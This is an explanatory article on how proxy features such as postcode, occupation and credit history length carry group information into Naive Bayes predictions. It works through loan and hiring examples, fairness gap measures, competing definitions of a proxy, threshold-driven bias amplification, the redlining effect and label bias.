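# Proxy features in Naive Bayes: how non-sensitive attributes carry group information into predictions

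## Naive Bayes and its independence assumption

Naive Bayes is a classification method that uses the recorded features of a case, such as the words in an e-mail or the entries on a loan form, to assign the case to a class, such as spam or likely to default. For each class, it starts with how common the class is and multiplies that by the probability of each of the case's features within the class. This treats the features as independent of one another within each class, and the method is called naive because of that assumption. Older papers also call it simple Bayes or idiot Bayes.

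A lender can leave race and sex out of its data, and its model may still approve one group more often than another, because other features, such as postcode or occupation, correlate with group membership. These features are called proxies, and they can carry group information into any classifier. Naive Bayes has a further weakness: it can count the same information several times when several features share it. A gap between groups in a model's decisions does not by itself show which of these two effects produced it.

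### From Bayes' rule to a product

Write Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 for the favourable one (the loan was repaid) and Y = 0 for the unfavourable one, and x1, …, xn for a person's values on n features. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the favourable outcome for that person:

P(Y=1 | x1, …, xn) = P(Y=1) × P(x1, …, xn | Y=1) / P(x1, …, xn)

The first factor, the prior, is the overall share of favourable outcomes. The second, the likelihood, is how common this exact combination of feature values is among people with the favourable outcome. The denominator is the same for both outcomes and only rescales the two probabilities so they add up to one.

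The likelihood is the hard part. Ten yes/no features make 1,024 combinations and twenty make more than a million, so most combinations will turn up rarely or never in the training data, and nobody can estimate their frequency. Naive Bayes gets round this with one assumption:

P(x1, …, xn | y) = P(x1 | y) × P(x2 | y) × … × P(xn | y)

For ten yes/no features the model now needs ten probabilities per class, where the full table needs 1,023.

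Naive Bayes assumes that features are conditionally independent given the outcome, meaning that once the outcome is known, one feature carries no further information about another. This is weaker than assuming that the features are unrelated. A steady job and large savings may go together in the whole population, and the assumption still holds if they do so only because both are more common among people who repay. The two must be unrelated within the group of repayers and within the group of defaulters. Langley and Sage (2013), in *Induction of Selective Bayesian Classifiers*, a 1994 paper that went online much later, call this assumption unrealistic in the natural world, where correlated features routinely violate it. They also report that the method still performs surprisingly well. One team in the 1980s included it in a comparison as a straw man and found that it matched more sophisticated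 techniques.

### Training is counting

Training the model consists of counting. Langley and Sage describe the whole procedure as keeping tallies of all cases, of each class, and of each pairing of a class with a feature value. The prior P(Y=1) is the share of training cases with the favourable outcome, and P(xj | y) is the share of cases in class y that have the value xj. For a numerical feature such as age, one usually computes the mean and variance within each class and takes the probability from the normal curve with those parameters. Training does not involve searching for a best setting, and the order of the cases makes no difference.

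Zero counts need a small repair. If no past defaulter came from a certain postcode, the estimated probability of that postcode among defaulters is zero, and that one zero wipes out the whole product. scikit-learn's *Naive Bayes*, the manual page for the method in a Python library for machine learning, gives the standard remedy for categorical features:

P(xj = t | y) = (number in class y with value t + α) / (number in class y + α × number of possible values)

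With α = 1 this is Laplace smoothing, which amounts to adding one imaginary case per value.

Naive Bayes estimates each feature's probabilities only from that feature's own counts. If the bank adds more features to the data, the probabilities for the existing features do not change.

### The score is a sum

Dividing Bayes' rule for Y = 1 by the same rule for Y = 0 removes the denominator, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

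log [P(Y=1 | x) / P(Y=0 | x)] = log [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)] + Σj log [P(xj | Y=1) / P(xj | Y=0)]

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the favourable outcome, which serves as the person's score. The right-hand side is the prior log-odds plus one term per feature. Each term is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the feature's value is among favourable outcomes than among unfavourable ones. The logarithm is positive for values more common among favourable outcomes, negative for values less common among them, and zero for values equally common in both. *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2012) calls this logarithm the "weight of evidence" and defines the classifier by its prior log-odds, its list of weights and a threshold. A score r corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−r)).

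Because the score is a sum, the prior cancels when two people are compared, and the difference between their scores is the sum of the differences between their feature terms. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) derives this for a weighted version of the method. Two applicants who differ in a single feature therefore differ in score by a fixed amount, whatever their other features are.

### A loan example

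A hypothetical bank has records of 1,000 past loans. Borrowers repaid 600 and defaulted on 400. On the bank's form, applicants state whether they have a salaried job and whether they live in the north or the south of the town. The table gives the counts, with natural logarithms to two decimals.

| Feature value | Among 600 who repaid | Among 400 who defaulted | Likelihood ratio | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
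| Salaried | 420 (0.70) | 140 (0.35) | 2.00 | +0.69 |
| Not salaried | 180 (0.30) | 260 (0.65) | 0.46 | −0.77 |
| North | 360 (0.60) | 120 (0.30) | 2.00 | +0.69 |
| South | 240 (0.40) | 280 (0.70) | 0.57 | −0.56 |

The prior log-odds are log(600/400) = 0.41. A salaried applicant from the south scores 0.41 + 0.69 − 0.56 = 0.54, which corresponds to odds of 1.71 to 1 and a repayment probability of 0.63. A salaried applicant from the north scores 1.79, which corresponds to a probability of 0.86. The difference of 1.25 in log-odds comes from the address alone. Applicants without a salary have a repayment probability of 0.58 in the north and 0.28 in the south.

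Naive Bayes assumes independence when it adds the two feature terms. It estimates the share of repayers who are both salaried and from the south as 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28, or 168 people. The bank could look up the true number in its files, but Naive Bayes does not use it.

### From a score to a decision

The hypothetical bank must approve or reject each applicant, so it approves those whose score is above a chosen threshold. A probability threshold p corresponds to a log-odds threshold of log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 for p = 0.5. At p = 0.5, the bank rejects only unsalaried applicants from the south. At p = 0.6, it approves all salaried applicants and no others. At p = 0.7, it approves only salaried applicants from the north. The scores are the same in all three cases, so a gap in approval rates between groups always depends on both the model and the threshold.

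Thresholds can also distort the overall rate of approval. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017), in *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, show this with a model that has one yes/no feature and two equally common outcomes. Suppose 30% of people with the favourable outcome have the feature, against 10% of the others. The model's probabilities average one half, which matches the true rate of favourable outcomes. But only people with the feature get a probability above 0.5, and they make up 20% of the population, so only 20% receive the favourable decision. In this set-up, the rate of favourable decisions matches the true rate only when the two groups' percentages add up to 100.

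The scikit-learn documentation describes Naive Bayes as a decent classifier but a bad estimator, and warns users not to take its probabilities too seriously. This is also a practical reason not to read much into a threshold of "60% likely to repay".

### Two ways to measure a gap

S is the sensitive attribute, the group characteristic on which a decision should not depend, with S = 1 for the advantaged group and S = 0 for the disadvantaged one. Ŷ is the decision, with Ŷ = 1 for a favourable one. Y is still the recorded outcome, which may itself be unfair. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give the example of an employment bureau that labels a match successful if the company hired the candidate. If companies favoured white men for board positions, the labels contain that preference, and a model that predicts them well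 will repeat it. Outcomes recorded wrongly to the disadvantage of one group are a case of label bias.

The decision gap compares the rates of favourable decisions:

decision gap = P(Ŷ=1 | S=1) − P(Ŷ=1 | S=0)

The demographic parity difference, also called the Calders-Verwer score among other names, runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate. It is the relevant measure when there is reason to distrust the recorded outcomes, because it does not use them.

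The equal opportunity gap makes the same comparison, but only among people whose recorded outcome is favourable:

equal opportunity gap = P(Ŷ=1 | S=1, Y=1) − P(Ŷ=1 | S=0, Y=1)

Equal opportunity is the relevant measure when the record is trustworthy and the concern is whether people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the criterion.

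Suppose 600 of the bank's past borrowers were men and 400 were women. If the bank applies its model to all of them with the threshold at 0.6, it approves exactly those with a salary. Suppose these are 384 of the men (64%) and 176 of the women (44%), so the decision gap is 20 percentage points. Of the 400 men who repaid, 300 had a salary (75%), as did 120 of the 200 women who repaid (60%), so the equal opportunity gap is 15 points.

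The two measures can give different results. A perfect predictor would approve only the applicants who repay, here 67% of the men and 50% of the women, so its equal opportunity gap would be zero but its decision gap would be 17 points. Hardt and colleagues therefore object that demographic parity, which requires a decision gap of zero, rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the groups differ in their outcomes. They add that a lender could meet the requirement by choosing carefully among the applicants of one group and carelessly among those of the other, as long as the percentages match. Both objections are sound if Y is accurate. If it is not, the equal opportunity gap can miss unfair treatment, because a woman whom an employer wrongly turned down has Y = 0 in the data and is left out of the calculation. Kamishima and colleagues accordingly tie the demand for equal rates to the assumption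 that the training labels may be unfair.

### Where the method is in use, and the data for testing it

Naive Bayes is old and simple, and it is still used because it is fast and needs little training data. scikit-learn currently offers five versions, and its documentation lists document classification and spam filtering as the method's famous successes. Fairness researchers also use it as a baseline, often on one or both of two census datasets.

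The Adult data come from the March 1994 US Current Population Survey (*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, 2022). The task is to use entries such as education, occupation and weekly hours to predict whether a person's income is above $50,000. The Dutch data come from the 2001 census of the Netherlands, and the task is to predict whether a person has a high-level (prestigious) occupation. Sex is the sensitive attribute in both datasets.

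In both the Adult and Dutch data, the recorded outcomes differ by sex before anyone trains a model. Kamiran and Calders apply the decision gap formula to the labels in the Adult data, which cover 32,650 men and 16,192 women, and find a gap of 19.45 points. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) reports that 62.6% of the men and 32.7% of the women in the Dutch data have a high-level occupation, a gap of about 30 points.

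Kamiran and Calders cut the Dutch file from 189,725 records to 60,420 by removing minors, people with unknown professions and people in some middle-level professions, so its gap describes the people who remain and not the Dutch workforce. Versions of Adult also vary. Le Quy and colleagues drop everyone with a missing entry and keep 45,222 of the 48,842 people, while the file that Kamishima and colleagues use has 15,696. Two papers that report a gap "on Adult" may therefore have measured it on rather different sets of people.

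## What makes a feature a proxy

Calling postcode a proxy for race can mean that where people live is related to their race, which anyone with census data can check, or that a particular credit model uses postcode as a stand-in for race. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) starts from this ambiguity, surveys the definitions in use, and concludes that no single definition is the correct one. Depending on the author, a proxy is a feature that correlates with the group, allows somebody to work out the group, predicts the outcome only because of the group, or changes decisions. Whether postcode, occupation, credit score or length of credit history counts as a proxy therefore depends on the definition.

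### Association with the group

Under the loosest definition, a proxy is any feature that correlates with group membership. By that definition, all four features are proxies. Postcode correlates with race wherever neighbourhoods are segregated. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) found lower average credit scores among Black and Hispanic Americans than among non-Hispanic white and Asian Americans, and lower scores among people under 30 than among older people. Length of credit history correlates with age because young people have not had time to build a long one.

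*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) reports the mutual information between features in the Adult census data, which measures how far knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. Occupation scores 0.099 with sex and 0.012 with race. The highest score for sex is 0.271, for relationship, a feature that gives a person's position in the household (husband, wife, child and so on). The paper describes the scale as running from 0 to 1, but its published counts reproduce the 0.271 only with natural logarithms, and on that scale a perfect proxy for sex would score about 0.64 in these data. Occupation therefore removes about 16% of the uncertainty about a person's sex, and relationship about 43%.

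This definition covers nearly every feature, because most correlate at least weakly with race. The strength of the correlation also depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a correlation that is absent in the world as a whole, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta, and asks whether a hiring model that employers use mostly in Atlanta contains a proxy. Requiring a minimum correlation would not fix the definition either. A genetic test for the sickle-cell allele correlates with race, but a doctor who uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia is hardly using it as a stand-in for race.

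### Capacity to reconstruct the group

A second definition is based on how accurately one can recover the group from the feature. Weerts and colleagues call this proxy capacity, a term they take from Tschantz. They distinguish simple proxies, which are single features, from complex proxies, which are sets of features that together reveal the group. Their example of a complex proxy involves a school that admitted only boys until it became co-educational. Some years later, many of its graduates are women, so attendance alone may not reveal a person's sex. But every graduate above a certain age is a man, so a model that has both school and age can infer the sex of these older graduates.

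Complex proxies make it hard to rule out proxies in a dataset by inspecting one column at a time. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) cites a result by Talia Gillis, who trained a model to predict race from the variables in US mortgage reports. Together, these variables predicted race better than ZIP code did. A lender that drops ZIP code may therefore keep more information about race than it removes.

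The natural way to measure a complex proxy is to do what Gillis did. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, who use the measure in experiments on biased training data, define proxy strength as follows. Train a classifier h to predict the sensitive attribute S from the non-sensitive features x, and compute its AUC (the area under the ROC curve):

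sAUC = AUC(h), where h(x) estimates S

The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen member of the group a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, with ties counting as half. It ranges from 0.5 for random guessing to 1 for a classifier that separates the groups perfectly. For example, a classifier could predict sex using only whether the Adult data list a person as a husband. About 60% of the men are husbands, and so is one woman, presumably through a recording error. These men score higher than practically every woman, and the remaining 40% of men tie with the women, so the AUC is 0.60 + 0.40/2 = 0.80. The full sAUC uses all the non-sensitive features.

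The sAUC depends on the classifier. Tschantz describes a case in which a person belongs to the group exactly when one of two yes/no features is "yes" and the other is "no". If the four combinations are equally common, neither feature alone gives any information about the group. A linear classifier then has an sAUC of 0.5, as does Naive Bayes, which adds up one term per feature, while a decision tree reaches 1. Weerts and colleagues therefore recommend measuring capacity with the same type of model as the one that makes the decisions.

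Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, define proxies using logic instead of probabilities. They start from abductive explanations, which are minimal sets of a person's feature values that guarantee a decision whatever the person's other values are. They add background knowledge, meaning constraints that all real people satisfy. A feature is then a proxy if, in some context that mentions neither the feature nor the group, the feature's value determines the person's group and the context alone does not. At least one real person must fit the context and have that feature value.

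Sonna and Grastien give an example from the German credit data, a standard test set, in which they find no single woman who applied for a car loan. The single people in the data who applied for one are therefore all men. The model rates one male applicant a good risk, and the explanation for that prediction includes being single and wanting a car. The explanation does not include gender, but it can apply only to men, so Sonna and Grastien count it as proxy discrimination. They also show why changing an applicant's gender to see whether the decision changes can be an unreliable test. Two models may agree about every real person and differ only about people who do not exist, such as single women with car loans. One model would then fail the test and the other would pass.

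This account finds complex proxies and explains individual decisions, which an average over a whole dataset cannot do. But it requires a proxy to identify the group with certainty. One single woman with a car loan would remove the constraint, and a postcode where 95% of residents belong to one group is not a proxy unless some context rules out the other 5%. The account therefore suits links that hold by definition, such as the one between "husband" and "male", better than links that arise from where people live or what work they do.

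### A test for revealing values

Lenders also have legal reasons to look for proxies. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, in which a lender treats applicants differently because of a prohibited characteristic, from disparate impact, in which a neutral rule harms a protected group more than others without sufficient business justification. Kumar and colleagues reported in 2022 that the Supreme Court had accepted disparate-impact claims in housing but had not ruled on them under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, though lower courts allowed them. Federal agencies have since begun to withdraw from disparate-impact enforcement.

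Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, offers a test for lenders concerned about disparate treatment. Sharma works for the US lender Upstart, which funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods. The test looks for any part of a feature's range in which one group is heavily concentrated. For a categorical feature such as occupation, each value is a region. For a numerical one such as length of credit history, the regions are intervals, for instance tenths of the population. The lender computes the group's share of the people in each region and flags the feature if the largest share reaches a threshold T:

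T = B × π / (1 − π + B × π)

Here π is the group's base rate (its share of the whole population), and B is the strength of evidence the lender requires, expressed as a Bayes factor. This factor is how many times as common the region is among members of the group as among everyone else. Naive Bayes weighs features with the same kind of ratio, but with the outcome in place of the group.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule in odds form. The odds that a person in the region belongs to the group equal B times the odds for the population at large:

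share / (1 − share) = B × π / (1 − π)

Solving for the share gives T. A fixed cutoff, such as flagging any region where the group makes up at least 95%, would be simpler but would treat groups of different sizes very unequally. A share of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. For a group that makes up half the population, the starting odds are 1 to 1, so the region has to raise them by a factor of 19. For a group that makes up 3%, the starting odds are 0.03/0.97, or about 0.031, so the region has to raise them by a factor of about 614. A feature could therefore reveal a lot about a small minority without being flagged. Fixing B and letting the threshold vary with group size removes this inequality.

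| Group's base rate (π) | Bayes factor needed to reach a 95% share | Threshold T if B = 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 614 | 0.37 |
| 0.20 | 76 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 19 | 0.95 |
| 0.80 | 4.75 | 0.99 |

Sharma compares the test with average measures on 10,000 simulated records with a base rate of 0.2. In one feature, the group is concentrated in a narrow band in the middle of the range. At a simulated strength of 40, the largest group share is 0.86, above the threshold of 0.83, while the correlation is 0.02 and the AUC is 0.52. This comparison slightly understates what the AUC can detect, because Sharma ranks people by the raw value of the feature, and no such ranking can isolate a band in the middle. In the simulation, the band holds about 45% of the group and 1% of everyone else, so a classifier that isolated it would have an AUC of about 0.72. Rare values make a stronger case for a local test.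 When only 1% of people have the revealing value, even a perfect use of it barely changes an average measure, but Sharma's test still detects it.

The Adult data contain one such occupation, private household service. With B = 19, the threshold for women is 0.904. Of the 242 people in this occupation, 94% are women, and the lower confidence bound of 91% is just above the threshold. Sharma's test flags no other occupation for either sex. For men, who are the majority in these data, the threshold is 0.975, and only the value "husband" reaches it. Occupation thus looks like a moderate proxy for sex on average and an extreme one for a few hundred people.

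Length of credit history would probably fail the test for age, since nobody aged 25 has a thirty-year credit record. Postcode fails if even one district is segregated enough. Sharma lets the lender choose B and suggests using as a guide features that reviewers already accept despite group differences, such as the credit score. A lender that follows this advice sets B high enough for the credit score to pass, so the test cannot show whether accepting it was justified. The choice of B also affects the result in another of Sharma's illustrations, where the lowest levels of schooling are a proxy for the census category "some other race" in California at B = 3 but would not be at B = 19.

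The test also covers only simple proxies, as Sharma acknowledges. Several features can together reveal the group even if each stays below the threshold, and sAUC can detect this. But even when sAUC is near 0.5, a rare value can still reveal a few people's group membership.

### Predictive only through the group

The Federal Reserve's definition concerns why a feature is useful. Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010), in *Does Credit Scoring Produce a Disparate Impact?*, worry about variables that predict repayment only as surrogates for group membership, and not within any group. Sharma draws this as a causal graph in which the feature is associated with the outcome only through the group, so the feature adds no information about the outcome once the group is known.

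Suppose 70% of one group and 50% of another repay their loans, wherever they live. The first group makes up 80% of residents in the north of a town and 20% in the south. Then 66% of northerners repay (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5) and 54% of southerners do, so address predicts repayment. But address does not predict repayment within either group, so it is a proxy under this definition. If a factory closure in the south had also made repayment harder for both groups there, address would predict repayment within each group and would not be a proxy.

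Federal Reserve staff applied the idea to real credit files, matching the records of 301,536 people with demographic data from the Social Security Administration and building a credit-scoring model. They then re-estimated the model on people of a single race, where a feature that served only as a proxy for race should lose its weight. The scores hardly changed, and the staff concluded that the model's credit characteristics were not proxies for race or ethnicity to any substantive degree. When they did the same for age, older people's scores rose and younger people's fell. They traced the change to length of credit history, which served partly as a proxy for age but also predicted repayment among people of similar age.

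Whether length of credit history is a proxy depends on the definition. The Federal Reserve counts a characteristic as having a "differential effect" if its usefulness comes at least partly from standing in for the group, and length of credit history meets that test. Under Sharma's stricter definition, a feature with any predictive value of its own is not a proxy, however closely it follows the group. This excludes length of credit history, as well as the credit score, which predicts default within every major demographic group. It very likely also excludes occupation as a predictor of income, since managers earn more than cleaners among both women and men.

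The definition gives a sensible result for the sickle-cell test, because the allele predicts the disease within every race. Sharma objects that the definition depends on the prediction task, so the same feature can be a proxy in one model and not in another. Sharma also objects that it ignores how much the feature reveals about the group. Kumar and colleagues add that the Federal Reserve worked with linear models, where a coefficient shows how much a variable matters. For more complex models, researchers do not agree on how to measure a variable's importance. The definition also examines features one at a time, so it misses complex proxies.

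### Influence on the decision

For some authors, whether a feature is a proxy depends on whether the model uses it. Tschantz calls this proxy use and describes two main ways to test for it. One is to change the feature, hold all other inputs fixed, and see whether the output changes. The other is to let the inputs that depend on the feature change with it. The two tests can give different results. Weerts and colleagues imagine a hiring model that gives hardly any weight to an applicant's degree subject and a lot to years of programming. Changing the subject alone barely changes the score. But computer science students program during their studies, so a computer science graduate who had studied something else would have fewer years of programming and a lower score.

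Whether each of the four features passes this test depends on the model and sometimes on the threshold. In the earlier loan example, the address changes no decisions at a threshold of 0.6, but at 0.7 it determines the decision for every salaried applicant.

A strong proxy can also have no effect on the scores when group membership is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose women make up 40% of the borrowers who repay and 40% of those who default, and that 90% of women and 10% of men live in a certain district, whether or not they repay. The district is then home to 42% of repayers (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) and 42% of defaulters. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so Naive Bayes gives it no weight, although 86% of the borrowers who live there are women.

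*Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection* (Khodadadian, Nafea and colleagues, 2021) builds this condition into its measure of a feature's discriminatory impact. The measure is the product of three quantities: the information about the outcome that the feature shares with the group, the dependence between feature and group, and that same dependence among people with the same outcome. If any of these is zero, the measure is zero, as it is for the district, which carries no information about the outcome.

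Weerts and colleagues point out that a model with a complexity penalty may also drop a proxy when more informative features are available. Standard Naive Bayes has no such penalty and weighs each feature separately, so a proxy that correlates with the outcome keeps its full weight even when the other features already contain the same information.

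## How group information enters a model that never sees the group

Naive Bayes gives weight to a feature value that is more common in one outcome class than in the other. The people in those classes belong to groups, whether or not the training data record it. Splitting an outcome class by group shows what this does to the likelihoods:

P(xj | y) = P(xj | S=1, y) × P(S=1 | y) + P(xj | S=0, y) × P(S=0 | y)

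This is the law of total probability, so it holds for any feature in any data. P(S=1 | y) and P(S=0 | y) are the two groups' shares of outcome class y. If group 1 makes up most of the favourable class and little of the unfavourable one, feature values typical of group 1 will tend to be more common in the favourable class, and Naive Bayes will treat them as evidence for a favourable outcome.

*Handling Conditional Discrimination* (Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, 2011) illustrates the effect with an invented admissions example. A university has 1,000 female and 1,000 male applicants. Of the women, 800 apply for medicine and 200 for computer science, and the men do the reverse. The selectors admit 15% of women and 25% of men to medicine, and 35% of women and 45% of men to computer science. If they had admitted both sexes at the average of the two rates, the overall admission rates would have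 been 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. The actual rates are 17% and 43%, because most applicants for medicine are women and most for computer science are men.

A model given only the programme learns these overall rates. It predicts an average admission rate of 37.8% for men and 22.2% for women, a gap of 15.6 points. The even-handed rates would give a gap of 12 points. The extra 3.6 points come from the selectors' bias against women, which the model has learned as a penalty for choosing medicine.

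### An example with one proxy

Suppose an employer has performance ratings for 1,000 past employees, 500 from each of two groups. Managers rated 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 as good. In group 1, 90% live in the north of the town, compared with 10% in group 0. Within each group, northerners and southerners have the same share of good ratings. Address is a strong proxy for group (its sAUC is 0.90), but it doesn't help predict ratings once group is known.

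| | Good rating | Poor rating |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, north | 270 | 180 |
| Group 1, south | 30 | 20 |
| Group 0, north | 20 | 30 |
| Group 0, south | 180 | 270 |

Among the 500 people with a good rating, 290 live in the north, and among the 500 with a poor one, 210 do. The mixture identity gives the same likelihoods, 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58 and 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42. A northern address therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.58/0.42 = 1.38, and a southern one 0.72. The prior odds are even, so the model predicts a good rating with probability 0.58 for anyone who lives in the north and 0.42 for anyone who lives in the south.

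When a feature is unrelated to the outcome within each group, as address is here, the difference between its two likelihoods is a simple product:

P(x | Y=1) − P(x | Y=0) = [P(S=1 | Y=1) − P(S=1 | Y=0)] × [P(x | S=1) − P(x | S=0)]

In the example, this is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. If managers had rated half of each group as good, the first factor would be zero and address would get no weight, just as the district with mostly women borrowers got none in the earlier example.

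However, equal outcome rates prevent a feature from carrying group information into predictions only if the feature doesn't predict the outcome within the groups. Suppose two groups are the same size and half of each repay their loans. In group 1, 90% of repayers and 70% of defaulters have a long credit history, compared with 30% and 10% in group 0. Overall, 60% of repayers and 40% of defaulters have one, so the likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. A bank that approves everyone with a long history accepts 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0, although the two groups repay equally often.

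### What the threshold adds

Now suppose the employer hires every applicant with a predicted probability above 0.5, and that the applicants resemble the past employees. It hires all northerners and no southerners, or 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0. This gap of 0.80 is four times the 0.20 gap in the labels. The average scores differ by only 0.13 (0.564 for group 1 and 0.436 for group 0), so the large gap arises when the employer turns scores into decisions.

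Any threshold between 0.42 and 0.58 produces the same decision gap of 0.80. Below 0.42 the employer hires everyone, and above 0.58 it hires no one, so the gap is zero in both cases. The size of the label gap hardly affects the decision gap. If 51% of group 1 and 49% of group 0 had good ratings, the predicted probabilities would be 0.508 and 0.492, and a threshold of 0.5 would still give a decision gap of 0.80.

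*Mind the Gap* (2024) calls this bias amplification and gives an extreme case, in which a company uses only applicants' sex to predict a positive outcome. The company's scores exactly match the true probabilities, which are 0.51 for men and 0.49 for women. With a threshold of 0.5, every man gets a favourable decision and no woman does, so 98 of the 100 percentage points of disparity come from the threshold.

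Amplification is strongest when the features carry little information about the outcome. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (2024) proves this for calibrated classifiers, whose probabilities match the true frequencies, when each case is assigned to its most probable class. Every case goes to the most common class if the features carry no information, and each class receives its true share if they predict perfectly. In between, the classifier's average error limits how far the predicted shares can be from the true ones. The theorem is about the overall share of each class, but it also applies to the northerners in the example on their own. The data don't distinguish one northerner from another, so the employer hires all of them, though only 58% would get a good rating.

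*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) finds a similar effect in Naive Bayes. Even when the features are independent within each class and the model is the best possible one, it predicts the more common class too often if the features separate the classes poorly.

Adding a more informative feature can shrink the decision gap. Suppose the employer adds a skills test that 80% of people with good ratings pass and 20% of people with poor ratings pass, in both groups and in both parts of town. Passing has a likelihood ratio of 4, which outweighs the 0.72 for a southern address, and failing has a ratio of 0.25, which outweighs the 1.38 for a northern one. At a threshold of 0.5, the employer hires exactly those who pass. They make up 56% of group 1 and 44% of group 0, so the decision gap is 0.12, which is smaller than the gap in the labels. The address still changes the scores but no longer changes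 any decision. Several proxies that shift the score in the same direction could together outweigh the test.

### Why other classifiers do the same

The leak in this example is not specific to Naive Bayes. With a single feature, Naive Bayes makes no independence assumption, so its probabilities are the shares of northerners and southerners with a good rating. A lookup table or a decision tree with one split would give the same 0.58 and 0.42, and so would logistic regression, a model that fits its weights directly to the outcomes. With address as the only feature, no classifier can be right more than 58% of the time, and hiring northerners achieves that rate.

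Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give an identity that holds for any score. It splits each group by outcome, where the mixture identity above splits each outcome by group. If p1 and p0 are the shares of favourable outcomes in the two groups, it takes this form for yes/no decisions:

decision gap = p1 × (gap among people with Y=1) + (1 − p1) × (gap among people with Y=0) + (p1 − p0) × (predictive signal)

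The predictive signal is the favourable-decision rate among members of group 0 with Y=1 minus the rate among members of group 0 with Y=0. For a perfect predictor, the first two terms are zero and the signal is 1, so the decision gap equals the label gap, 0.20. For the employer who uses only the address, the gap is 0.80 both among people with good ratings and among people with poor ones, and the signal is zero. The overall decision gap is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80. All of it comes from treating people with the same recorded outcome differently, so the employer cannot defend it by pointing out that the groups' ratings differ.

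Smola and Smola use the identity to show that when outcome rates differ between groups, no useful classifier can remove the decision gap both overall and within each outcome. Doing so would require (p1 − p0) × (predictive signal) to be zero. Because p1 and p0 differ, the predictive signal would have to be zero, so the decisions would not help predict the outcome.

### The redlining effect

If the employer's model could use group membership directly, it would hire all of group 1 and nobody from group 0, with a decision gap of 1 and an accuracy of 60%. Removing the group from the data lowers the gap to 0.80 and the accuracy to 58%. Kamishima and colleagues explain that much of the gap remains because removal makes the decision independent of the group only among people with the same feature values. Two northerners from different groups get the same decision, but far more members of group 1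 are northerners.

Sweeney described a real case in 2013. Web searches for first names more common among people of African descent brought up advertisements mentioning arrest records more often than searches for names more common among people of European descent. The system optimised the number of clicks, and nobody had designed it to use race.

Data mining research on this problem began with *Discrimination-aware data mining* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2008), which showed that removing all discriminatory attributes is not enough when other background knowledge is available. The paper studied rules extracted from past decisions. The longer version, *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, gives a hypothetical rule that assigns 95% of people in the New York neighbourhood 10451 to the bad credit class. The rule does not mention race, but suppose census data show that 80% of the residents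 are Black. Even if everyone outside the bad class is Black, the rule still puts at least 75 of every 80 Black residents, or about 94%, in the bad class. The figure for the whole city is 25%.

Calders and Verwer (2010), in *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification*, proposed three ways to correct a Naive Bayes classifier for this problem. In their data, most of the model's gap between men and women remained after they removed the sex attribute. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, credit them with naming this the "red-lining effect", after the practice of drawing red lines on maps around neighbourhoods with many minority residents. The term is probably a little older, since Kamiran and Calders trace it to their own 2009 paper *Classifying without discriminating*, which also used Naive Bayes.

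### Biased records and real differences

Calders and Verwer were concerned with label bias, and the employer's ratings could contain it. Suppose 60% of each group did good work, but managers gave poor ratings to a third of the good workers in group 0, regardless of where they lived. Then 40% of group 0 would have good ratings, and every count in the table would stay the same. Naive Bayes would learn the same likelihoods as if the groups' work had really differed, and any other model trained on the file would also learn the same thing in both cases.

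The model's accuracy differs between the two cases. If the ratings are accurate, hiring only northerners is right for 58% of applicants. If managers marked group 0 down, it is right for 58% of group 1 and 42% of group 0, or 50% overall, while hiring everyone would have been right for 60%. The employer would not notice the lower accuracy, because testing against the recorded ratings would still give 58%.

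Kamishima and colleagues (2012) call unfair labelling a serious problem because it is hard to detect and correct. They suggest that even a small set of fairly labelled cases could help by showing how the recorded labels differ from the true ones.

In experiments, researchers can add the bias themselves and keep the true labels for comparison. Ceccon and colleagues changed favourable labels to unfavourable ones in the disadvantaged group and trained models on the altered data. The models then correctly identified fewer of that group's favourable cases. Changing the labels harmed fairness considerably more than reducing the group's share of the data did.

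*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) shows that an audit against biased labels can find a gap between subgroups shrinking when it is actually growing. The paper studies models that mark which pixels of an image belong to an object. On one dataset of faces, when label bias was raised from 50% to 75%, the gap measured against the biased labels fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, while the gap measured against clean labels rose from 5.5 to 17.0.

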